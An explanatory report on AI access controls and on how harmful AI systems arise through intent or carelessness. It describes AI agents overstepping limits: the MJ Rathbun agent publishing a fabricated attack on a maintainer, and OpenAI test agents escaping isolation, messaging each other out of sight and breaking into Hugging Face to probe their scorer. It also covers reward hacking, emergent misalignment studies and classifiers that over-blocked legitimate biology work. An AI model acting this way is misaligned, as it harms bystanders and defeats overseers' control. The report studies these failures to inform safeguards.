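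Comparing the two models is informative because they started from the same code, but the number 52 means little by itself. Anthropic warns that it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. Someone building a harmful system would probably start from a public training program that others had already made efficient, and would save much less.

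In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate such gains. Even an accurate figure would be of limited use in judging an access restriction, because it compares Mythos Preview with no AI rather than with the next-best model.

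Anthropic has also let agents run a whole research project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

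OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a claim about research in general. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

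In OpenAI's measurements, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and it calls the measurements preliminary. Its median researcher uses more than $600 worth of model output a day at public prices. Few people working alone could pay that for long, so the figures may be a better guide to what a state or a large company could do.

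### Engineering without judgement

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that has no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and credit for renting chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

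The agents completed all the engineering. They repaired faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised most of the project's collaborators, who had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the scaffolding, to extend the deadline by a day and to request clearer writing.

The research itself went wrong early. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, they added caveats and kept the same approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent.

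Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own answers to the questions. Still, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in different scaffolding and saw nearly all the same failures, though stronger models have come out since.

The result is only partly reassuring about harmful systems. Someone who gives an existing model harmful instructions and tools needs competent engineering, which the agents supplied, but not an original idea. An agent's poor judgement would be a bigger obstacle for someone who has to invent a method, such as one for planting a hidden aim that survives testing. It can also spoil a simple crime, as when JadePuffer's agent failed to save its encryption key.

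### The skill of the person asking

A capable person can supply the judgement that a model lacks. Talos concluded from the attackers' logs that what someone achieves with AI depends largely on the skill they already have.

At the low end, a person with little grasp of programming wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic. A model wrote one that worked at a basic level, but the person struggled to repair or extend it. An experienced bulk-mailer who was weaker at programming got further. AI built and ran a large mailing platform for him, though the signatures that prove an email's origin were broken throughout the period Talos observed. At the top end, skilled operators built Hephaestus, a toolkit of agents that can carry out an attack without human control, from surveying the target to securing lasting access. Talos found that its operators had broken into several organisations, mainly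 in South-East Asia.

Hephaestus is a harmful AI system, so this is evidence about the activity that access controls are meant to prevent. But it is weak evidence about how much AI help adds, because Talos had no comparison group and could only study attackers careless enough to leave their logs behind. Even without AI, skilled people also achieve more than less skilled people.

If skilled people do gain more from a better model, the formula overstates what a restriction achieves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 50 attempters are 40 novices and 10 experts. Novices succeed 15% of the time with the restricted model and 10% with the substitute. For experts the rates are 90% and 60%. The averages are still 30% and 20%. Suppose also that the restriction still stops 40 people, but that 38 of them are novices, because experts are better at getting round it:

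38 × (0.15 − 0.10) + 2 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 2.5

The restriction now prevents 2.5 harms instead of 4, although it stops the same number of people. A provider that counts closed accounts would not notice the difference.

### A trial of harmful building

None of this work measures the success rates in the formula. The benchmarks test agents without a person who has a purpose and can correct their mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI measured expert employees doing legitimate work with in-house tools. Kirgis and colleagues graded originality, which most harmful builders don't need, and Talos could not see how the same attackers would have done with a different model.

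A randomised trial could give a much closer estimate. The organisers would recruit people at several skill levels, such as office workers who have never programmed, working programmers and machine-learning engineers. Within each level, they would randomly assign people to one of three groups. One group would get help from the restricted model, another from the best open-weight model, and the third would have web search and ordinary programming tools but no language model. Everyone would have two weeks and the same budget.

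The task should be harmless but involve the same steps as building a harmful agent. Participants could build an agent that searches a simulated company's emails, documents and databases for ten hidden codes, using passwords the organisers supply. They would have to write scaffolding, connect tools, and get the agent to recover from errors and keep working unsupervised. Every finished agent would run on the same model, so any difference between the groups would come from the help participants had in building them. A harmless task also avoids refusals, which would otherwise hide what the restricted model can do.

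The organisers would set the criterion for success in advance. They might run each agent three times on fresh copies of the company, without its builder present, and count it as a success if it found at least eight codes within a day in two of the three runs. The uplift in the formula is the difference in success rates between the first two groups. The group without a language model would show how far someone would get if there were no substitute.

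Such a trial would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 290 people in each group. Detecting a difference between 30% and 5% requires only about 35 in each. Measuring uplift over no AI therefore takes far fewer people than measuring uplift over the best substitute, and a small trial could easily detect the first but miss the second. Separate results for each skill level would require even more people.

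Volunteers looking for codes are not criminals, and the task leaves out breaking in, hiding from the police and collecting money. The trial would not measure how many people attempt to build harmful systems or how many of them a restriction stops. Providers' records of closed accounts could help estimate those numbers, but they omit everyone the provider failed to notice. The organisers would also have to repeat the comparison when a stronger open-weight model came out, because the measured uplift applies only to the models they tested.

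## Preventing harmful systems built by carelessness

Identity checks let careless builders through because their purposes are lawful. Since the checks stop almost none of these builders, other measures have to prevent the harm their systems could cause.

A builder without ill intent can end up with a harmful system in three main ways. The model may learn more from its training data than the builder intended, it may learn to earn its reward by cheating, or the builder may give an agent loose instructions and wide permissions.

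### Training data that teaches more than intended

Suppose a company wants a coding assistant that writes in its house style, so it fine-tunes a model on a few thousand pieces of its old code without checking them for security flaws. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that the damage from training on flawed code can spread well beyond the code a model writes, while the company would expect flawed code at worst. *Nature* published a version of their study in January 2026.

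Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer that contained a security weakness. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. According to a Japanese press summary from Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave no misaligned answers to that set. Misaligned answers here are roughly those that show malice towards people or encourage illegal or unethical acts. One such answer was that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. They had picked questions that might draw out bad answers, so customers would probably see fewer in ordinary use.

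*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two comparison groups in which the effect did not appear. One group of models learned from secure code, and the other learned from insecure code in conversations that presented it as educational. Because the second group's training code was also insecure, the flaws alone can't explain the effect. The models that showed it seem to have learned something from the example of an assistant that provides dangerous code without warning.

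In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside the model for the cause of emergent misalignment. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into millions of distinct patterns. One pattern, which they called the toxic persona, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made those answers rarer. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a bad character because that makes the bad answers more likely, and this strengthens the character's other habits too.

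Wrong advice on health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, among other subjects, also produced the effect, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurdly wrong advice, and a builder who only skims the data is more likely to miss it.

It is less clear how much bad data a builder can use without making a model misaligned. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the mix. Of the six smaller models in *Activation Oracles* (2025), trained on half bad advice and half ordinary chat, only one showed a significant effect, at 18%. The three models in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) were more susceptible, giving misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated prompts after fine-tuning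 on medical, financial and sports material.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) trained open-weight models from three families only on bad advice, and all of them became misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, made the models as misaligned as training on all 5,900. These small sets contained no good advice to dilute the bad, so the result doesn't mean that a data set with 5% bad examples would have the same effect.

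A builder whose data is mostly sound therefore probably doesn't need to worry about severe misalignment. Ordinary human-written data produced only weak misalignment in the OpenAI experiments. The danger is greater for a builder who collects a small, specialised data set from a single bad source.

### A reward that can be earned by cheating

Builders can also fine-tune a model with rewards, often using an automatic checker that scores each attempt at a task. If a shortcut scores as well as doing the task properly, training strengthens the shortcut. This is called reward hacking. In a well-known early example, a system playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

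A careless builder might reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. The agent could write a correct program, or it could find the expected answers and copy them. Both get the same score, so nobody can tell them apart without reading the attempts. If copying is rewarded, the builder ends up with an agent that cheats on programming tasks and may behave badly elsewhere too.

Some evidence for the wider effect comes from a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Paulo and colleagues cite it as showing that training a model on episodes of reward hacking makes it generally misaligned, with harmful answers in settings unrelated to the training. Wang and colleagues found a milder effect when they trained models to cheat on real coding problems. The models' misalignment rate was 0% on the standard questions for emergent misalignment, but they became more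 deceptive, made more things up and were more likely to sabotage oversight.

Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model with a grader that rewarded inaccurate advice, and the model became more misaligned as training went on. The model received only a score from the grader, with no examples of bad answers to imitate. The researchers rewarded bad advice on purpose, but a builder could do so by accident if their grader cannot distinguish good advice from bad.

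### Loose instructions and wide permissions

A builder can also produce a harmful system without training a model. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long and included invented facts.

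The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's account on The Shamblog, reproduces the operator's statement and the file that defined the agent's personality. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog often about its work. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for agents that work unattended, and scheduled most of its own tasks. When it mentioned comments on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

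The operator said that nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh and that nobody read the post before it went up. The personality file described the agent as "a scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. It also included instructions not to be an asshole and not to leak private information, with everything else fair game. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared.

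Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. In an earlier post on The Shamblog, he had worked out from public records that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. This pattern makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against direction by the operator, who could have messaged the agent at any time.

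If the operator's account is true, the agent pursued a harmless aim, getting its code accepted, by harming the person who stood in the way. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that roughly a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent. Shambaugh was well placed to respond because he understood such agents and had time to publish a rebuttal that day.

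### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Systems built by experts can also cause unintended harm, though an amateur's inattention could explain the matplotlib episode. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI has expert staff, a security team and strong commercial reasons to avoid such an event.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another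 through an internal service for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had been stuck on impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit did not allow a break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had no safe way to give up. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without breaking in, but in their messages they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got the codes. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents expected, so the attack gained them nothing.

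The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is no longer a collection of local bugs once a model can reason about its own evaluation. The July attack is a good example, and it also had roots in training. OpenAI found that training had reinforced attempts to probe hidden files and system settings, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

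OpenAI missed several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the internet in late May, and that the evaluation continued despite an alert on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several warnings that the company failed to act on. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the software service, wiping an earlier message board in the process, and restarted the tests. OpenAI says the people in charge of that repair did not know what the message board meant.

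Carelessness explains only part of this. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped through flaws that were unknown at the time. But the company ran capable models with reduced safeguards, gave them impossible tasks, and did not turn on the monitoring it used on many training runs. None of these choices required ill intent or a lack of skill. A large organisation can be careless even when its employees are not, because the person who sees a warning may be unable to stop the work.

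METR used AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to analyse much of the record, and it did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

### What access control misses

Stricter checks on who may use a model would not have prevented either incident. MJ Rathbun's operator wanted to improve scientific software, so a provider that asked about the purpose would have had no reason to refuse access. OpenAI was using its own models, so no outside provider controlled its access. Safety researchers built the misaligned models described earlier, and such checks would probably not have stopped them either.

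A provider could monitor what customers do instead of verifying who they are, but MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. A provider can also refuse to fine-tune a model on obviously harmful data, which would catch some careless customers, but subtly wrong advice in the data may go undetected.

Access controls help more when they set the terms on which people get a model. A provider could ship its agent software with safe default settings and require builders to request riskier ones. Legal liability would give builders another reason to take care. But preventing harm from carelessness depends mostly on precautions that apply to every builder, whatever their identity or purpose.

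### Narrow permissions and isolation

The simplest precaution is to let an agent prepare actions that it cannot carry out alone. The agent MJ Rathbun could have written its blog posts as drafts for its operator to publish, which would at least have given the operator a chance to read them. Happe and colleagues object to human approval because a criminal can simply approve the attack, but that objection does not apply to an operator who is only careless.

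Restricting an agent's permissions is also more dependable than giving it instructions. The personality file included an instruction not to be an asshole, and its effect depended on how the model interpreted it. If the agent's account doesn't have permission to publish, the agent can't use it to publish, however the model interprets its instructions.

The main drawback of requiring approval is that it takes up the operator's time. MJ Rathbun's operator wanted an agent that needed no supervision, and might have switched approval off on the first day. Dania Durnas of the security company Aikido, whom The Shamblog quotes, argues that OpenClaw is "only useful when it's dangerous". She exaggerates, since an agent could still find bugs and draft fixes without permission to publish anything. But somebody who has to approve fifty actions a day will stop reading them, so it makes sense to require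 approval only for actions that affect other people or can't be undone.

OpenAI has published the best figure on default settings. After the attack, it built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The instructions and scaffolding of the public ChatGPT product could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer over records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI made these measurements itself, with hindsight, and the hundredfold figure is how large the reduction can be, not the average. Even so, it suggests that a builder who removes a product's default safeguards loses a lot of protection.

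Isolation means running an agent on a machine cut off from anything it could damage. A separate virtual machine costs little, and the agent MJ Rathbun ran on one. This protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent could still submit code and publish posts through its accounts. Isolation has to restrict what an agent can send out as well as what it can reach on the operator's systems.

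Restricting what goes out is harder and more expensive. OpenAI's agents needed a service for installing software, and they got out through it. METR understands that nobody had designed that service to keep its users apart. OpenAI has since begun building stricter isolation, intended to stop a breach of one system from giving access to the internet or other internal networks. It paused some training for the work and still had its largest planned training run on hold when it published its account in late August. It reports significant costs and delays but gives no total. A small company could not afford the same response, though it would also rarely run tens of thousands of agents skilled at breaking into computers.

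### Testing before release

A builder who has fine-tuned a model can test it for emergent misalignment at little cost. If a model gives a misaligned answer with probability *r* each time, the chance that *n* answers contain none is:

(1 − r)^n

At a rate of 20%, only 20 answers are needed:

(1 − 0.20)^20 ≈ 0.01

Paulo and colleagues put 44 questions to each model ten times, which gives 440 answers. With that many, a tester would be about as likely to catch a rate of 1%:

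(1 − 0.01)^440 ≈ 0.01

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that the tester recognises bad ones. Answers to the same question tend to be similar, so a real test is somewhat weaker than calculated. Another model can mark the answers, so the whole test might take an hour.

Repair can also be easy. Wang and colleagues started with the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. They warn that other kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to fix.

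Builders can also clean the data before training. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, an existing harmfulness filter separated the two almost perfectly. When all the advice was bad, removing the 20% that the filter rated most harmful made no significant difference. A builder should therefore use a filter to remove all the bad examples, not just the worst ones.

Tests can miss problems they weren't designed to detect. The models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat scored perfectly on the standard questions despite being more deceptive. The toxic persona pattern was more active in one of them, and also grew stronger in models trained on data with only 5% bad examples, before any misaligned answer appeared. Reading such patterns could give early warning, but it requires access to the model's internals and specialised tools, which most builders lack.

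Testing an agent takes more imagination than questioning a chatbot. A tester would have had to reject MJ Rathbun's code and see what it did. To check whether an agent has learned to cheat, a tester must give it an impossible task and see whether it stops. ExploitGym showed that such a test can itself cause harm if the agent can reach the outside world. OpenAI says it is building more training tasks that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, but it has not yet published results.

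### Warnings from the coding model

Many careless builders will use a coding model to set up their system, and that model could warn them if, for example, an agent can publish text nobody has read or rewrite its own instructions. At that stage, the builder can still fix either problem in a minute. Warnings take almost no effort to produce, but builders will start to ignore them if most are trivial.

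Neither incident tested such a warning, so its value can only be inferred. The July records suggest that models can often recognise when something is wrong. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on anyway, while others refused to take part. Recognising the problem did not stop the first agent, but it would be enough for a model to warn a person, who would then make the decision.

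People are the less reliable part of this arrangement. OpenAI had warnings in May and June. The agent MJ Rathbun told its operator about the angry response to its post, and the operator replied only that it should "act more professional". The agent ran for six days after publishing the attack. A warning would therefore work better if the software stayed off until the builder had made a choice. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for its most severe alerts, under which staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

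### Tracing an agent to its operator

When other precautions fail, somebody has to be able to find the operator and get the agent switched off. Shambaugh could see the agent's account and its posts but couldn't identify its operator, so he publicly asked the operator to come forward. After the operator did, Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and the account became inactive. He has called for rules on identifying agents and tracing them to their owners, including duties for the platforms where agents operate.

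A platform such as GitHub, where the agent in the matplotlib case submitted its code, could require a verified owner for every automated account. The owner's name could stay private unless the agent caused harm. This would burden the platform, which would have to check identities and guard the records, and people with good reasons for anonymity. Nobody has shown that such a scheme would make operators more careful. The matplotlib case shows only that without one, a victim depends on the operator's goodwill.

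The July attack shows that tracing can be slow even with good records. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, although it had launched all of them and held the logs. METR estimated that reconstructing the agents' behaviour afterwards used about $400,000 worth of model credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

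A label attached to an agent's requests could shorten that delay by showing the owner of a target system whom to contact. Well-meaning builders would have little reason to remove it. But an agent that breaks into other people's accounts, as OpenAI's did, sends its requests under their names, so a label attached to its own account would not appear in the victim's records.

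## Sorting users into access tiers

Identity checks do little to stop careless builders, but they may keep dangerous capabilities from people who mean harm. A provider that uses them this way sorts users into access tiers, which determine the capabilities each user may use. The provider has to decide what to withhold from the public, what evidence to require from people who want more access, what each tier unlocks, what conditions users in each tier must meet, and how to withdraw access.

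### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this approach its name. At the time, AI developers mostly debated which parts of their research to publish. Shevlane argued that withholding information works badly for a technology with both good and harmful uses, because nobody can learn just enough to achieve only the good ones. For example, Microsoft researchers worried about the offensive text their chatbot DialoGPT produced, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it in full.

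A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can let people use it without giving them a copy. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer can refuse or record requests, limit the number of queries, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

Shevlane distinguished use controls, which govern who may use a system and for what, from modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls. He called AI "dual use" on two levels, because people can use a system directly for harm or turn a harmless system into a harmful one. Modification controls protect the provider's own model, but they don't stop a user from asking that model for help altering a different one or building a new system from scratch.

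### One model under two names

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model as two products: Claude Fable 5 for the public, with classifiers (separate models that flag possible misuse), and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users, with some of those safeguards lifted. The vetted users were at first the partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix flaws in important software. CyberScoop reports that the project began in April with about 50 partners and later added about 150 organisations in 15 countries.

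Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one of them flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. An honest user whose request is flagged by mistake therefore still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one, which made it easier for Anthropic to have the classifiers flag a wider range of requests. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, an Anthropic manager describes the launch settings as "deliberately more conservative".

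Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback to the weaker model, but the rate could be much higher for specialists. If biologists and security testers account for 2% of sessions, all of their sessions could trigger a fallback and the overall rate could still be below 5%.

Keeping the two products separate depends on the classifiers as much as on the vetting, because anyone who gets past the classifiers can use the abilities of Mythos 5 without applying. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (one method that defeats the safeguards on many kinds of request) and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic doubts that it can rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can catch people before they use them at scale.

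Anthropic also grants permissions by field. Glasswing partners got the model without its cyber safeguards. For selected biologists, Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. If a single level of trust covered every field, a bank's highly trusted security team would also get help designing biological viruses, which it has no reason to want. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists that grew out of this approach.

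### Requests blocked by mistake

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its tests had indicated that the model could significantly help a weapons developer, and harmful biology often looks like medicine. For example, scientists making a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it protects against, and the developers of captopril, a blood pressure drug, started from toxic components of snake venom.

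The access tiers disadvantaged ordinary users as well as scientists. People who asked about their own symptoms or lab results got the weaker model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers, and The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes "a flood of false positives".

Anthropic narrowed the classifier over several weeks. Staff rewrote the rules for what it should flag, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. In Anthropic's tests, the August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

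Anthropic did not publish a corresponding figure for how many harmful requests the new classifier misses compared with the old one. The change mostly benefited patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so it remained unusable for professional biology. A classifier can learn to tell a patient's question from a virologist's, but it has far less information to work with when an honest virologist and a dishonest one ask the same question. Anthropic therefore needs to know who is asking. In August, it had only just enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists.

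In September 2026, Anthropic also reported that its newest cybersecurity safeguards, released with Fable 5.1, blocked 60% fewer harmless requests. Part of the improvement came from a policy change, since Anthropic now lets the public version look for vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. A provider can reduce false alarms by permitting more, so the percentage alone doesn't establish that the classifier has become more accurate.

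### Proving identity and purpose

Security professionals who need more than the public version allows can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. It had a single level of access until 6 October 2026, when Anthropic divided it into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out what each applicant must provide.

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and how they will use the model. The lowest tier, Defense Access, requires little else, and Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two days.

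The middle tier, Red Team Access, is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission. A testing firm must show one recognised credential, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent contract, report or client reference. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

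These documents establish that an applicant exists and has done security work before, but not what the applicant will do next. They are still useful because the security profession has a fairly clear test of legitimate purpose, which is whether the system's owner agreed to the attack. Anthropic does not ask to see each agreement, but a member who attacks a system without one has plainly broken the terms.

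Identity documents also establish only the facts they were collected to establish. A US order of 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", and it suspended both models for everyone.

Some applicants fail for reasons unrelated to their honesty. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the risks that a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access and that the organisation could divert the capabilities elsewhere. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

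### What the tiers unlock and require

The three tiers form a ladder, but only within cybersecurity. Anthropic's safeguards on biology stay in place at every level.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
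| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's access covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Login and security | Multi-factor login; API keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, phishing-resistant login and no long-lived keys | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, with single sign-on and managed devices that have malware protection |
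| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that existing Glasswing members will move to Specialized Access.

Several of the login rules are meant to make stolen accounts less useful. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a customer's program to the provider, and it works for anyone who has it. The operators of the attack agent that Symantec captured relied partly on stolen keys. A key that expires within a week is much less useful to a thief. Phishing-resistant login, for example with a physical security key, won't work on a fake website. Neither measure helps if an intruder already controls an approved user's computer.

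Anthropic's instructions are inconsistent about API keys in the two upper tiers. In the application rules, Anthropic asks organisations to replace keys at least every seven days, but the set-up steps for its developer console require them to turn keys off. The console enforces some conditions automatically. A workspace stays inactive until it meets the requirements, and an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access to every workspace until it is back within the limit. For background checks, Anthropic instead asks organisations to attest that they carry them out.

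Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although organisations with an existing exemption don't have to do so for internal work. Some activities are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

Members may use the programme only for their own organisation's security unless Anthropic separately approves a service for customers. The easiest service to get approved is one in which the member's staff run the model and the customer receives only a reviewed report or repaired code. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access carries the greatest risk because a malicious user can steer the model, while someone who receives only a patch cannot. Anthropic's own scanning product follows the same approach. Customers submit code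 they own, Mythos 5 searches it for flaws, and they receive a list of findings and suggested repairs. Limiting the output lets a provider serve many more people without judging each one's character.

### Withdrawing access

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a member approved before the three tiers existed, limits permission to the uses the member described when applying. A reviewer can't easily tell from an application whether the stated purpose is sincere, but Anthropic can later compare that purpose with what the member does.

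Withdrawal works only on future use. A member who has already produced an exploit or an attack tool keeps it.

Anthropic makes these decisions at its sole discretion. Shevlane anticipated the objection that a company selling AI services may be the wrong judge of who should have them, since it has a commercial interest in granting access and is accountable to nobody when it refuses. He suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the standards. The US government's role in reviewing Specialized Access is a partial step towards this, though it may not reassure applicants in other countries.

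### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI runs a similar scheme for security work. Axios reports that only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners get unrestricted access to OpenAI's cyber-capable models. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, working through the application for Anthropic's programme, and finding the two similar.

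In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting access. It concedes that its standard safeguards can significantly hinder researchers with beneficial aims.

An existing contract gives a provider a payment history and a legal department to call, and outsiders can inspect a laboratory's biosafety controls. But relying on these checks excludes scientists who have no institution. Anthropic's Defense Access admits individuals, so it excludes fewer honest people in cybersecurity but has to rely on weaker evidence about applicants.

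### How access reaches the wrong people

The best-known failure began on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using the model since that day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information from an earlier data leak to guess where the model was.

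Bloomberg's report that unauthorized users accessed Anthropic's Mythos model is probably true in outline. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) traces the story to documents and one person familiar with the matter, and SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported it. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company found no evidence that the access affected its core systems. The claim that the group never used the model for cyberattacks comes from the same source, and the other outlets could only repeat it.

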